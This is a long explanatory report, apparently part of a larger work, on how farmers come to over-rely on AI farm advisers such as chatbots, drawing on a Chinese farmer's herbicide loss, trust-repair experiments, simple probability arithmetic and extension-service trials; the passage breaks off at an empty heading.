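The Birchip Cropping Group (BCG), which helped create Yield Prophet, launched a chatbot called ChatBCG in July 2025 and opened it to everyone that November, according to BCG's *Digital Innovation* (2025). The chatbot searches more than 30 years of the group's research. Cox (2025) says in *ChatBCG* that it supports decisions without making them. Growers already ask questions such as how much nitrogen to put on wheat after a dry start.

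Yield Prophet's users asked much the same question, but only after testing their soil. The chatbot is easier to ask, but good advice still depends on those soil facts. If the grower doesn't mention how much nitrogen is already in the soil and the chatbot answers from past trials, its advice may suit the average paddock but be wrong for this one. Yield Prophet's form had a space for soil nitrogen, whereas a grower using the chatbot may not realise that the figure is missing.

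A free voice chatbot avoids the cost and data entry that drove people away from the older programs, but its users may be less committed. A grower who has paid for soil tests has a reason to keep using Yield Prophet through a bad month, while a farmer who has spent one minute on a chatbot loses almost nothing by leaving. The price farmers pay is also a poor guide to whether the service will survive, because somebody still has to update it and answer complaints. Users of SIRATAC and GOSSYM/COMAX lost their service when the companies closed, regardless of what they thought of the advice.

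Useful abandonment will probably also look different with chatbots. SIRATAC answered one kind of question, so a grower who had learned its rule could stop using it altogether. A farmer who has learned from a chatbot when to spray for armyworm may stop asking about armyworm but keep asking about goats. To detect this, developers would have to track questions by topic, and then check whether the farmer's armyworm decisions remained good.

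The older programs' errors were also easier to understand. SIRATAC gave the same recommendation for the same inputs, and Yield Prophet's developers could tell users that poor soil data was the main source of error. Long experience with these programs could teach a grower when to overrule them. A chatbot may answer correctly one day and wrongly the next because the farmer worded the question differently, so even a farmer who remembers all its mistakes may have trouble predicting the next one.

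## How over-reliance develops after good advice or an apparent repair

In July 2026, a farmer in Chuzhou, in eastern China, lost about 10 hectares (150 mu) of sesame after following advice from an AI app that he had used successfully for more than a year. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), which reprints a report by the Chinese outlet Litchi News. The farmer, a 67-year-old man surnamed Wu, half-doubted the app at first. He asked it when to spray and fertilise, thought the answers were good, and eventually followed all its advice.

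On 10 July the farmer asked about weeds and insects in his sesame. The app produced a plan for spraying the whole field by drone with two herbicides and two insecticides. One of the herbicides was fomesafen, which farmers use against broad-leaved weeds in soybeans, but sesame is also a broad-leaved plant (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops*). The next day the sesame was dying faster than the weeds. The loss was an estimated 150,000 yuan (The Star, *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop*, 2026).

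A nearby pesticide dealer told reporters that fomesafen must not be used on sesame, so asking at the shop could have saved the crop. Wu said a single word of caution from the app would have been enough. Small print at the top of the conversation did warn that AI answers could be wrong and needed checking, but he had never noticed it.

The case doesn't show how often this happens. Nobody has counted the farmers who follow a chatbot's herbicide advice without harm. Wu's loss made the news because it was sudden and total, while a 5% loss from bad advice would probably go unreported. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* lists three reports, at least two of which rely on Litchi News, and notes that nobody has publicly confirmed which AI product was involved.

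### Good answers and less checking

Wu's account fits what psychologists call automation complacency. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes this as people becoming so comfortable with a technology that they expect it to work without knowing whether it will. A related term, automation bias, means following a machine's output without checking it.

Both kinds of over-reliance may come from how people divide their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot on their minds. It is often sensible to pay less attention to a machine that usually works, since this frees time for other jobs. But a farmer with weeds coming up across 10 hectares is likely to be busy just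 when a mistake would be most expensive.

*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable aid did worse than people with no aid. Some missed events that the aid failed to flag. A farmer who stops walking the field because the app hasn't warned of blight risks the same mistake. Others did what the aid wrongly told them to do, as Wu did. Whether an aid does harm overall depends on how well people do without it.

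The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. For a farmer, the extra work may be a trip to town to check the advice.

People's own reports of whether they check AI output are unreliable. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some people who said they verified a chatbot's output completely also described accepting its summaries uncritically. Making people more wary may not reduce their reliance either. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that set a language model's claims beside the evidence for them. People trusted the model less with this interface, but their reliance on it in their writing did not change significantly. They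 had little time and were learning an unfamiliar interface, so they might have changed more with practice. Still, Wu might have read the small print and sprayed anyway, since a general warning doesn't tell a farmer which answer to check.

Once checking declines, the farmer sees fewer of the tool's errors. Suppose a tool is wrong 10 times in 100, and the farmer checks 20 answers at random and assumes the other 80 were right. On average, the farmer finds two errors and concludes that the tool is 98% accurate, which makes further checking seem even less worthwhile. Some errors become obvious without a check, as Wu's did, but many do not. Students who never saw the right answers kept following an assistant that was always wrong.

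### From easy questions to dangerous ones

Farmers learn about a chatbot mostly from questions whose answers they can judge, but the risk is greatest when they can't judge the answer. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested whether trust carries over from the first kind of question to the second. They showed 300 people pictures labelled by a simulated AI and asked whether each label was right. Half of the participants saw animals and half saw shapes. Some pictures were familiar, such as cats and circles, so people could tell when the AI was wrong. Others showed obscure animals or shapes invented by the researchers, and people judged these no better than by guessing. The researchers never told participants the correct answers.

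People were more likely to accept the AI's name for an unfamiliar picture if it had just named a familiar one correctly. The odds of accepting were about 1.6 times as high as when it had just made a mistake, so someone who would accept half of the names after a mistake would accept about 62% after a correct answer.

This is a reasonable rule of thumb when an AI is about equally good at both kinds of question, but Pareek and colleagues warn that it misleads when the AI is better at one than the other. On farms, the difference can be large. In an early test of ChatGPT, UC Weed Science, a University of California blog, asked which insecticides growers could use against armyworms in California's water-seeded rice. ChatGPT named six, but only one was in use there. Newer models are much better, but it is still harder for a farmer to judge advice about local chemical rules than advice on when to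 sow.

In the three-task experiment on grammar, travel plans and pictures, participants chose whether to answer each question themselves or hand it to the AI. Biswas and colleagues found that people handed over more questions when they thought the AI was more accurate. They estimated that the odds of handing over a question were about 18% higher when a participant's belief about the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher. Among people who thought the AI was equally accurate, those who were more confident in themselves handed over fewer questions.

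These estimates roughly show how much trust earned on one kind of question affects what people do on another. If a farmer finishes a run of easy questions believing that the tool is 90% accurate instead of 30%, the farmer's initial estimate of its accuracy on the next topic would be about 18 points higher. That would raise the chance of following the advice from, for example, 50% to about 58%.

The effect is modest, but participants saw the correct answer after every question, so a mistaken belief could not last long. Wu, by contrast, got his first correction after the drone had sprayed. Biswas and colleagues also found that once they accounted for what people believed about the last task, the AI's actual accuracy on it made no further difference to expectations about the next. A good impression based partly on luck may therefore carry over as well as one based on the tool's ability. This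 carryover may explain why students made more mistakes after seeing a video-search tool's strengths first.

### How many good answers justify not checking

A long run of good answers is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. If each answer has the same independent chance p of being wrong, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 3%, a run of 100 right answers would still happen about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So after 100 right answers, a farmer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. For other run lengths, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n.

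Whether 3% is low enough depends on what an error costs. Suppose that a wrong herbicide costs 10,000 units of currency, and that having a knowledgeable person check the product name costs 5 in time and travel and always catches the error. Checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.05%. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, the farmer would need about 3 ÷ 0.0005, or 6,000, answers without an error.

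| Cost of an error | Checking (at a cost of 5) pays above an error rate of | Clean answers needed to exclude that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | about 30 |
| 500 | 1% | about 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | about 6,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | about 60,000 |

A farmer who asked one spraying question a week would need about 115 years to collect 6,000 answers. A developer with thousands of users could collect them much faster, but would need an expert to review them.

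Wu has 150,000 yuan at stake, so the same 0.05% threshold would apply if a trip to the dealer cost him 75 yuan. Even if he had asked one question a day for a year and every answer had been right, the error rate could still be as high as 0.8%. At that rate, spraying the whole field without checking would cost him about 1,200 yuan on average.

A farmer can act on a best estimate without excluding an error rate with 95% confidence, but checking can still be worthwhile after 100 right answers. Under the simple updating rule, a farmer who starts at 80% with a strength of 2 will then put the chance of an error at about 0.4%. The expected loss from not checking is about 39, nearly eight times the cost of the check. The estimate does not fall to 0.05%, where the expected loss equals the cost of the check, until the farmer has seen about 800 right answers, or about 8,000 if the starting belief has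 a strength of 20.

All these answers have to be of the same kind. A hundred good answers about fertiliser dates are weak evidence about herbicide advice, and answers from before a software update may be weak evidence about the new version. The answers also count only if the farmer would have noticed an error. If the farmer checked only 10 of the 100 and never learned whether the rest were right, an error rate of up to 26% remains possible.

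By the same arithmetic, after 100 correct answers of the relevant kind, a check that costs 5 isn't worthwhile if an error would cost less than about 170. A farmer who stops verifying advice on when to weed may therefore be relying on the tool appropriately. Over-reliance begins when the farmer also stops verifying advice on what goes into the sprayer. If a check catches only half of the errors, the error rate above which checking herbicide advice is worthwhile doubles to 0.1%, which is still far lower than a single farmer's experience could establish.

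### Who keeps using a tool after it fails

An early failure might prevent over-reliance by keeping the farmer alert. It could also make over-reliance more common among a tool's remaining users, because the people who keep using it may be the ones who trusted it most.

Suppose 1,000 farmers start out thinking a tool is 80% accurate. Half hold that belief loosely, with a strength of 2, and half hold it firmly, with a strength of 20. All of them get a wrong first answer. The farmers with the loose belief lower their estimate to 53% and stop using the tool, while those with the firm belief lower theirs to 76% and keep using it. The average estimate across all 1,000 is now 65%, but a survey of active users would find 76%. A developer who saw only the survey might think the failure had done little damage.

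The remaining users in this example are not too trusting, since the tool is right 80% of the time. The danger comes if the people who stay check less than those who leave. Imagine 100 users, 50 who check every spray recommendation and 50 who check none. An early error drives away 30 of the checkers, who noticed it, but only 10 of the others. Of the 60 who remain, 40 never check, so the share of users who spray without checking has risen from half to two-thirds, even though no individual has become more careless.

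Some evidence suggests that more trusting people keep using AI for longer. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that university students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it significantly more than those who used it less. But use can also build trust, and a single survey can't separate the two effects. Biswas and colleagues found that people with more general trust in automation expected more of the AI before seeing it do anything. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with a starting estimate about 8 points higher, and these people would need to see more errors before giving up. People who knew more about AI also had slightly higher starting estimates.

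Selection could also work the other way. A farmer who checks every recommendation loses little when one is wrong, so has less reason to stop using the tool than a neighbour who sprayed without asking anyone. After an expensive error, the careful users might be the ones who remain. Regular users can be sceptical, as in the MorganMyers survey, where many of the American farmers used AI every week without trusting it. To find out which pattern is more common, researchers would have to measure how often farmers check the advice before the first failure, then follow everyone, including those who stop using the tool.

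### Apologies and updates

A failure can also lead people who keep using a tool to over-rely on it, if what follows the failure restores more trust than the tool has earned. Pareek and colleagues tested this in the second half of their experiment. Their AI named 80% of the first ten pictures correctly, then 20% of the next ten, then 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, it showed an apology, a denial of fault, a promise to do better, a notice that its underlying model had been updated, or no message.

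During the bad run, average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 4.4 to 3.7 for the animals and from 3.9 to 3.2 for the shapes. After the last set, people who had read about an update trusted the AI about 0.7 points more than people who had read nothing, although both groups had seen it perform equally well. The update group also trusted it more than participants had before it failed. People who had read an apology had the second-highest trust, but it was clearly higher only than that of people who had read a denial, who trusted the AI least. People who had read a promise trusted it about as much as people who had read nothing.

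Believing that the AI had improved was correct in this case, because its accuracy had returned to 80%. But it was no more accurate than at the start, so its performance did not justify trust above the starting level. The comparison of messages measured trust with a questionnaire, not how often people accepted wrong names, so it is evidence of excessive trust but not of over-reliance.

Over-reliance may develop because people who hear of an update discount the tool's old failures but still count its old successes. Suppose a farmer initially expects the tool to be right 80% of the time, gives that estimate a strength of 2 (the weight of two answers), and then sees eight right answers and two wrong ones. The new estimate is (1.6 + 8) ÷ 12, or 80%. If an update has really replaced the tool, none of the ten answers counts any more, and the estimate should return to the initial 80%. A farmer who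 discards only the two failures gets 9.6 ÷ 10, or 96%, before the new version has answered anything.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also notes that people tend to assume by default that an update is an improvement. A farmer who hears of an update still doesn't know whether the app now recommends the right herbicide for sesame, and asking it again would test only that one fault.

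A chatbot may also gain trust by correcting itself. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly bot that made a false claim about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, the bot corrected the claim itself, or an expert bot or a web page did. All three corrections changed people's minds about the claim equally well. But people rated the bot's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 if it had corrected itself and 4.8 if another source had, with a similar gap in ratings of its expertise. One participant wrote that the correction had reinforced their trust.

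Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repairs the error without harming the bot's credibility. Their design can't quite establish this, because every participant saw an error and a correction, so there are no ratings of an error-free bot for comparison. Participants also lost nothing by believing the bot about spinach. Wu's app corrected itself too, in a way, when he demanded an explanation and it named fomesafen as the cause. That answer was right and might impress a user who had lost less, but it came a day too late and only because he had asked.

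Experiments with robots suggest that words can only partly repair trust. In one experiment described by the University of Michigan, 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied them, explained them or promised to improve. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored its trustworthiness. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that a broken promise damages trust more than a simpler repair would have. So an apology is unlikely to keep people trusting a tool that fails often and obviously. But a farm chatbot's next serious error may be a season away or too small to see, and then farmers would have no sign that its apology was empty.

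*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports a finding that users trusted a robot significantly more when it attempted a repair, even an imperfect one, than when it did nothing. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) found that long explanations repaired trust best. In one of these explanations, the robot attributed its failure to a smudge on its cameras and added that a staff member had cleaned the lens, "so this won't happen again". More trust is justified if the lens was the problem, but the parcel's recipient can't tell whether it was, just as a farmer can't tell whether a developer has found the source of a bad answer.

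### Software that appears to learn

Believing that a tool learns from its mistakes has a similar effect. In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) asked 452 people, who could earn a bonus, to make forecasts with advice from a human or an algorithm. People who had not seen the adviser's results relied on the human and the algorithm about equally. Those who had seen the algorithm make errors relied on it less, unless its results showed that it was improving.

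This reliance may be appropriate, since an adviser that is improving deserves more weight than its average record suggests. That is less clear when people have only a description to judge by. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) report seven studies on why people avoid algorithms that make mistakes. People often wrongly assumed that an algorithm could not learn from its mistakes. They trusted it more when they were shown that its performance had improved, and also when it had a name that suggested learning.

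*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five more studies, in which 1,167 people made financial or health decisions with money at stake. They used an algorithm more if it was labeled as "learning", but they also responded to its actual accuracy. Once its advice was good enough, their use of it rose faster with the label than without it.

These researchers wanted to stop people from rejecting good algorithms, and the label could help a farmer who has given up on an accurate tool after one bad answer. But "learning" is a vague word for what a farm chatbot does. The underlying model may stay fixed for months, and a farmer's complaint may change nothing. After Wu's loss, the company's customer service said that the app had no knowledge base of its own and drew on public information online, and that staff would look into which source was responsible. A user who heard that the app "learns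 from its mistakes" could easily assume that it would never again recommend fomesafen for sesame.

### The missing experiments

No experiment has yet followed the whole sequence of an early failure, a repair, and later bad advice that people lose something by following. Pareek and colleagues kept errors away from the start of their first and last sets because they expected early mistakes to do more damage. They suggest that future work test repairs after errors at different stages. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (2025), all 68 participants saw an early error, in the third of 20 trivia answers, so the study can't compare a repair after an early error with one after a late error.

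Most research on chatbot apologies measures people's preferences. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people broadly preferred apologies that explained the mistake, but it had no group without an apology and did not measure reliance. One of the few results about behaviour, described in *When Robots Say No* (2025), comes from a simulated emergency. Fewer people followed a robot out of a building if its attempt at repair came after its failure than if it came during it. If timing matters that much, results from a message shown seconds after an error may not hold for a farmer who hears about an update months later.

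A farm trial could fill part of the gap without deliberately giving anyone bad advice. Researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of a chatbot's users about a real update and leave the others to discover it. They would then record how often each group asked someone else before spraying a chemical that was new to them. If the group told about the update checked less, and the new version was no more accurate about chemicals, the announcement would have caused over-reliance.

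## How extension workers, dealers and neighbours affect reliance

The farmer in Chuzhou might have saved his sesame by asking a nearby pesticide dealer. Most farmers can ask a dealer, an extension worker or a neighbour about an AI tool's advice, and many will have heard about the tool from one of them.

Extension workers, dealers and neighbours can affect reliance by vouching for an AI tool, filtering its advice, explaining its failures or pooling results from many farms. Each of these can change how much farmers use the tool without making them better judges of it, and farm trials have mostly measured use.

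### Vouching for a tool

When an extension worker recommends a chatbot, farmers will probably start with a higher estimate of its accuracy and may be slower to revise it. They would then be less likely to stop using the chatbot after an early error, whether it is a good tool or a bad one.

A recommendation is informative only if the person making it is more likely to recommend a good tool than a bad one. Suppose half of all farm chatbots are good, and an extension worker who has tested them recommends 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A chatbot this worker recommends has an 80% chance of being good. If a dealer recommends every chatbot that sends customers to the shop, the chance stays at 50%, however much farmers like the dealer. It also stays at 50% if the recommendation comes from an official with orders to sign up the whole village.

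BenYishay and Mobarak (2014), in *Social Learning and Communication*, tested who persuades farmers best. In 120 villages in Malawi, they promoted either pit planting (sowing maize in shallow pits that hold moisture) or a method of composting crop residues. They randomly assigned the job of promoting the method in each village to an extension worker, one lead farmer, or five "peer farmers" whom the village considered ordinary. Another 48 villages got no programme.

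In about half of the 120 villages, extension workers could earn a bicycle, lead farmers a large bag of fertiliser, and peer farmers a package of legume seed each. To earn these rewards, worth about $80 per village in total, they had to raise other farmers' average test score by 20 percentage points in the first year and the share using the practice by 20 points in the second.

Without a reward, peer farmers hardly learned the practices themselves, so they had little to pass on. Rewarded peer farmers scored about twice as high on the test as similar farmers without that role, and they persuaded more people than anyone else. J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi* gives different figures from the 2014 draft, but peer farmers rank first in both. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more common each practice was than in the villages without a programme.

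| Who spread the word, with a reward | Pit planting, 2014 draft | Pit planting, J-PAL | Composting, 2014 draft | Composting, J-PAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension worker | 5.5 | No increase | 19.0 | 12.6 |
| Lead farmer | 6.3 | 7 | 14.4 | 27.5 |
| Five peer farmers | 10.2 | 14 | 26.1 | 39.1 |

Farmers rated lead farmers as more trustworthy and more skilled than peer farmers, yet peer farmers with a reward were more persuasive. One likely reason is that peer farmers were more like the farmers they advised. At the start, 43% of farmers said that the average peer farmer's land was about as large as their own, compared with 34% for lead farmers. *Social Learning and Incentives for Experimentation and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2019), the published version of the study, concludes that people were most convincing if they belonged to the same group as the farmer or farmed under comparable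 conditions. It is sensible for farmers to choose whom to believe this way, because a wealthy farmer's success with a method is weak evidence that a poorer one can afford it.

The rewards did not make farmers suspicious of the peer farmers, whom they rated as more honest and knowledgeable in villages with rewards than in villages without them. This helps when the practice being spread is useful, and BenYishay and Mobarak found that these practices raised yields. But the second-year reward depended on how many farmers took up the practice, whether or not it suited their land. If a developer paid lead farmers for each person they signed up to a chatbot, and farmers did not discount paid recommendations, the payments would spread a bad chatbot as effectively as a good one.

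Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu (2017), in *Seeing is believing*, studied an extension system in Mozambique in which extension workers teach lead farmers, who are supposed to teach everyone else. All the villages had lead farmers, but only in some did the lead farmers attend a three-day course on a new technology. The course made lead farmers much more likely to adopt the technology but had little effect on other farmers. So a developer who trains lead farmers and then sees them using a chatbot every day can't assume that their neighbours use it too.

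### Filtering the advice

An intermediary can also check individual recommendations and block the bad ones. An extension worker might review 100 recommendations from the tool that gets 80 right, blocking 15 of the 20 wrong ones and, by mistake, 8 of the right ones. The farmer follows the remaining 77, of which 72 are right, and decides the other 23 alone, getting about 14 right because the farmer's own judgement is right 60% of the time. The total is about 86 right decisions, compared with 80 from following every recommendation.

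A less skilled worker could make things worse. If the worker blocks 8 of the wrong recommendations and 20 of the right ones, the remaining advice is slightly more accurate than before (83%), but the farmer makes only about 77 right decisions because the worker has blocked too much good advice.

Even skilled filtering can lead a farmer to overestimate the chatbot's accuracy. The farmer in the first example sees advice that is right 94% of the time and may credit the chatbot, although that figure also reflects the worker's filtering. If the worker then moves to another district and the farmer starts using the chatbot alone, its advice will be right 80% of the time.

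A trial in Myanmar provides some evidence that support from a person can improve how farmers use advice they get by phone. *Information delivery in times of crisis* (Goeb, Maredia and colleagues, 2025) reports on the trial, which took place among maize farmers after the military coup, when trust in outside information was low. One group got text messages about managing fall armyworm, another got text messages and support from a lead farmer, and a control group got neither. Both services improved farmers' knowledge. There was also suggestive evidence that farmers with a lead farmer's support spent more on pesticides and hired labour than the control group, and used pesticides more effectively to limit damage than farmers who got only the messages.

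Higher spending on pesticides shows only that farmers acted. More effective use is better evidence of appropriate reliance, since it suggests that farmers sprayed at a better time or in a better way. However, the messages were official guidance and presumably correct, so the lead farmers had little to filter out. The trial is evidence that lead farmers can help others apply good advice, but it does not show whether they would catch bad advice.

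Dealers know about products and see many farmers, but they earn money from sales. J-PAL's *Improving agricultural information and extension services to increase small-scale farmer productivity* (2023), a review of 41 randomised trials, describes one in India that gave dealers trial kits of a flood-tolerant rice and information to pass on to customers. Adoption among farmers rose by 56%, at least partly because dealers wanted to sell more seed. Text messages about the seed did not change what farmers knew or planted.

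In that trial, selling more of the seed was meant to help farmers as well as dealers, but their interests will not always match. A dealer can correct a chatbot that names the wrong herbicide and sell the right one, but loses a sale by correcting a chatbot that recommends spraying against a disease the crop doesn't have. Farmers who check advice with a dealer may therefore get good protection against buying the wrong product but little against unnecessary spraying, though the Indian trial did not test this.

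Extension workers usually have no product to sell, but they have very little time. In the Malawi trial, each was responsible for 2,450 households on average. If every household asked a chatbot one question a week, a worker who spent 40 hours a week just checking answers would have less than a minute for each. Checking only the riskiest advice is more realistic. If one question in 50 were about an unfamiliar chemical, the worker would have 49 answers a week to check, which would take about eight hours at ten minutes each.

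### Explaining a failure

After a bad harvest, an extension worker may be able to tell the farmer whether the advice was wrong or something else caused the loss. A correct explanation improves calibration because the farmer counts only the tool's own failures against it. The Tanzanian officer gave the tobacco farmers this kind of help by testing their fertiliser and finding it pure.

An adviser who always blames the weather for a tool's failures can lead farmers to trust the tool too much. Suppose a farmer initially expects the tool to be right 80% of the time and gives that expectation the same weight as two observed answers. After five right answers and five wrong ones, the farmer's estimate should fall to 55%. If the adviser explains away all five failures, it rises to 94% instead. An adviser who has publicly vouched for the tool may be especially tempted to make excuses for it.

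The forecast workshops in Zimbabwe are the best-documented attempt to explain an unreliable source to farmers. Patt, Suarez and Gwata held them every year from 2000 to 2004 in four farming communities, after the forecast of a drought in 1997–98 had gone badly. In Tudor Rose's account, the organisers invited about 50 farmers to each workshop. The farmers first reviewed the previous season's forecast, its rainfall and which crop varieties did best, then presented their own local signs for the coming season.

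The researchers presented the new official forecast only after that. They compared it with the local signs and answered questions. Together with the farmers, they used local rainfall records to convert the forecast's probabilities into amounts of rain. Extension workers then discussed which varieties to plant and when. Farmers said afterwards that they had more confidence in the forecast because they had been able to ask questions about it. They also appreciated the radio forecast more because they realised it was essentially the same.

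The researchers surveyed 495 households in 2003 and 2004. In two of the four communities, most workshop participants said they had used the forecast to change a decision, about five times the share among farmers who had only heard it elsewhere. In the other two, the people who attended were unusually good farmers, so the researchers could not tell what the workshops had added. Attendance was voluntary everywhere, so participants in the first two communities may also have differed from other farmers in ways the survey missed.

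Greater use of the forecast seems to have helped these farmers. The researchers compared each household's harvest with its own past harvests. In 2003, households that used the forecast did 3.6% better than those that didn't, a gap that could be due to chance. In 2004, the gap was 18.7%, and over both years it averaged 9.4%, which was statistically significant. Farmers chose for themselves whether to use the forecast, so part of the gap may reflect differences in skill or money. Still, the researchers measured harvests, while most extension research measures only whether farmers took the advice.

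The workshops in Zimbabwe worked much better than the recorded explanations in Karnataka, which hardly softened farmers' reaction to errors. The recordings explained forecast errors in general, whereas farmers at the workshops could compare a particular forecast with the rain that followed, ask why they differed, and discuss what to plant. The studies measured different things, so the comparison is rough, and neither the survey nor the workshops tested how participants reacted to the next failed forecast. A workshop also costs far more than a phone call, and one for 50 farmers would reach only a small part of 2,450 households.

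Farmers may also stay with a service longer if they can report its failures. J-PAL describes a trial in Rwanda in which some farmer groups got tools for giving feedback on a service that provided inputs and training. These groups were half as likely as others to lose members the following year. The feedback may have improved the service, which would have given farmers a good reason to stay, or farmers may have been more patient because they felt heard, even if the service was no better.

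### Pooling results from neighbours

One farmer sees too few results to judge a tool, so learning from neighbours should help. In *Learning About a New Technology*, Conley and Udry (2008) studied this in three villages in southern Ghana, where farmers were switching from maize and cassava to pineapples for export. The share of farmers growing pineapples rose from under 10% in 1990 to over 46% in 1997. The farmers disagreed widely about how much fertiliser to use.

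The researchers surveyed 180 households over two years. They asked each farmer whether they had ever gone to any of seven other randomly chosen people in the village for advice. The typical farmer had links with two people in the sample. The researchers compared the profit from each pineapple harvest with profits from nearby plots that had received similar amounts of fertiliser. They counted a surprisingly high profit as good news about that amount of fertiliser, and a surprisingly low one as bad news. They then looked at what the grower's contacts did at their next planting.

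Farmers responded strongly to bad news about the amount of fertiliser they were using. A one-standard-deviation increase in such news raised the chance that a farmer would start or stop using fertiliser from 13% to about 72%. Good news had no clear effect on whether farmers changed the amount they used, but those who did change moved towards amounts that had worked surprisingly well for someone they knew.

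Newcomers, who had begun growing pineapples in 1994 or later, responded to good news, while more experienced growers showed no sign of doing so. This fits the updating rule, since newcomers have seen few results. Farmers also responded selectively, to the results of experienced growers and of people about as wealthy as themselves.

Good news from a neighbour's plot had about as much effect as good news from the farmer's own plot among the 19 farmers for whom the researchers could compare the two. If farmers respond to chatbots in the same way, a neighbour's bad experience in the first week could drive a new user away almost as easily as the user's own. A neighbour's lucky run could also lead a farmer to rely too much on a chatbot.

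Luck seems to have spread mistakes among pineapple growers in Ghana. About a quarter of the farmers used more fertiliser after someone they knew did well with it, and their profits grew by an average of 122 cedis per plant. About as many learned from too few results and cut back after someone they knew did well with little fertiliser, and their profits grew by only 62 cedis. Conley and Udry think cutting back was a mistake, partly because nearly all the growers were using fertiliser when the two researchers returned several years later.

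All this rests on 107 changes in fertiliser use by 47 farmers, and it is easy to mistake shared conditions for learning. The researchers showed this with maize and cassava, which everyone already knew how to grow. They correctly found no learning when they used advice links to define who could learn from whom. But when they used distance instead, farmers appeared to learn a lot from their neighbours, because people who live close together get the same rain, weeds and pests. Similarly, if a whole village stops using a chatbot in the same month, bad news may have spread, but the phone network may also have failed or the harvest may have ended.

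### Why neighbours' results can mislead

Pooling farmers' results helps most when the results are independent. With ten answers from a tool that is right 80% of the time, the margin of error for its accuracy is about 25 percentage points. With 500 answers from 50 farmers, it shrinks to 3.5 points. But if a drought or a common pest affects everyone, the farmers' results will be alike. With a correlation of only 0.1 between any two results, the 500 answers are about as informative as ten independent ones, so the margin of error is again about 25 points.

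Farmers also hear about only some results, and a neighbour is more likely to mention a dead crop than advice that worked. If a tool is right 80% of the time but people are three times as likely to mention a wrong answer as a right one, farmers will hear about 60 wrong answers for every 80 right ones. The tool will then appear to be right only 57% of the time. In places where people hide their failures out of embarrassment, it would appear more accurate than it is.

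Many farmers' results never become known to their neighbours. In the Ghanaian villages, people considered it inappropriate gossip to discuss other farmers' activities, so news reached only those who had seen it or asked. In western Kenya, farmers with test plots for fertiliser and seed became 62.5% more likely to keep using fertiliser. According to J-PAL, their friends and neighbours did not use more unless the farmer invited them to watch the planting, fertilising and harvest. Those who came increased their use as much as the farmers with the plots. A chatbot conversation is even harder to observe than a field, because nobody else can see what the farmer asked.

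Farmers may also need more than one example to be convinced. J-PAL cites another trial of pit planting in Malawi, by Beaman and colleagues. By the second year, farmers who knew several of the trained farmers were 33% more likely to have heard of the method than farmers who knew none, and 90% more likely to use it. Waiting for a second example is a reasonable protection against luck, though two neighbours who followed the same extension worker are not really separate examples.

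Finally, a neighbour's land may be different. In Ghana, pineapple farmers did not clearly respond more to news from people with the same type of soil, although the sample was small. The problem is bigger with a chatbot because the advice also varies. Two neighbours who ask about yellow leaves may get different answers because they describe the leaves differently or grow different varieties. One farmer's good answer about maize may therefore be no evidence about the answer a neighbour will get, whereas a pineapple harvest is at least evidence about a particular amount of fertiliser.

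### One error on thousands of farms

An extension worker can correct a tool's mistake for thousands of households, or pass it on to them. Suppose 2,450 farmers decide independently and 20% of them, about 490, are wrong. Farmers can then compare their fields with those of neighbours who decided differently. If they all follow one adviser who is wrong 20% of the time, the average number of mistakes is the same, but one time in five they all make the same mistake, and farmers can't see from a nearby field what the right decision would have produced.

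Official advice can contain such errors. Kenya's agriculture ministry based its fertiliser recommendation on the amount that gave the largest harvest, but J-PAL reports that the most profitable amount for farmers was considerably lower. In Ghana, the official fertiliser recommendation for pineapples was more than ten times what farmers used on average. The farmers were probably using too little, but the recommendation may still have been more than was profitable, because Conley and Udry interpret it as the amount that maximised yields on test plots.

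Farmers are sometimes right to ignore extension workers' advice. In Bali, a local charity's extension programme recommended a way of growing seaweed that would have raised yields but lowered profits, and farmers kept to their usual method. Researchers who only counted how many farmers followed the recommendation would record this as a failure of extension, even though the farmers' reliance on the advice was appropriately low.

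A chatbot can appear to confirm an error in official advice, because extension workers may have learned from the same training manuals that FarmerChat searches. If a chatbot and a worker are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they agree on 68 questions out of 100 and are right on 64 of those, or 94%. If both follow the same manual, they always agree, and they are right 80% of the time. A farmer who hears them agree can't tell whether their errors are independent.

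Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes tests of FarmerChat in India and Kenya by Digital Green and the International Food Policy Research Institute. Preliminary observations suggest that farmers trust the chatbot significantly more when its advice fits their own experience and the messages they already get from advisory services. Checking a new source against familiar ones is sensible, and a farmer often has no other check. But it would lead farmers to trust a chatbot that repeats outdated official advice more than one that corrects it.

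### When an adviser makes a mistake in front of the farmer

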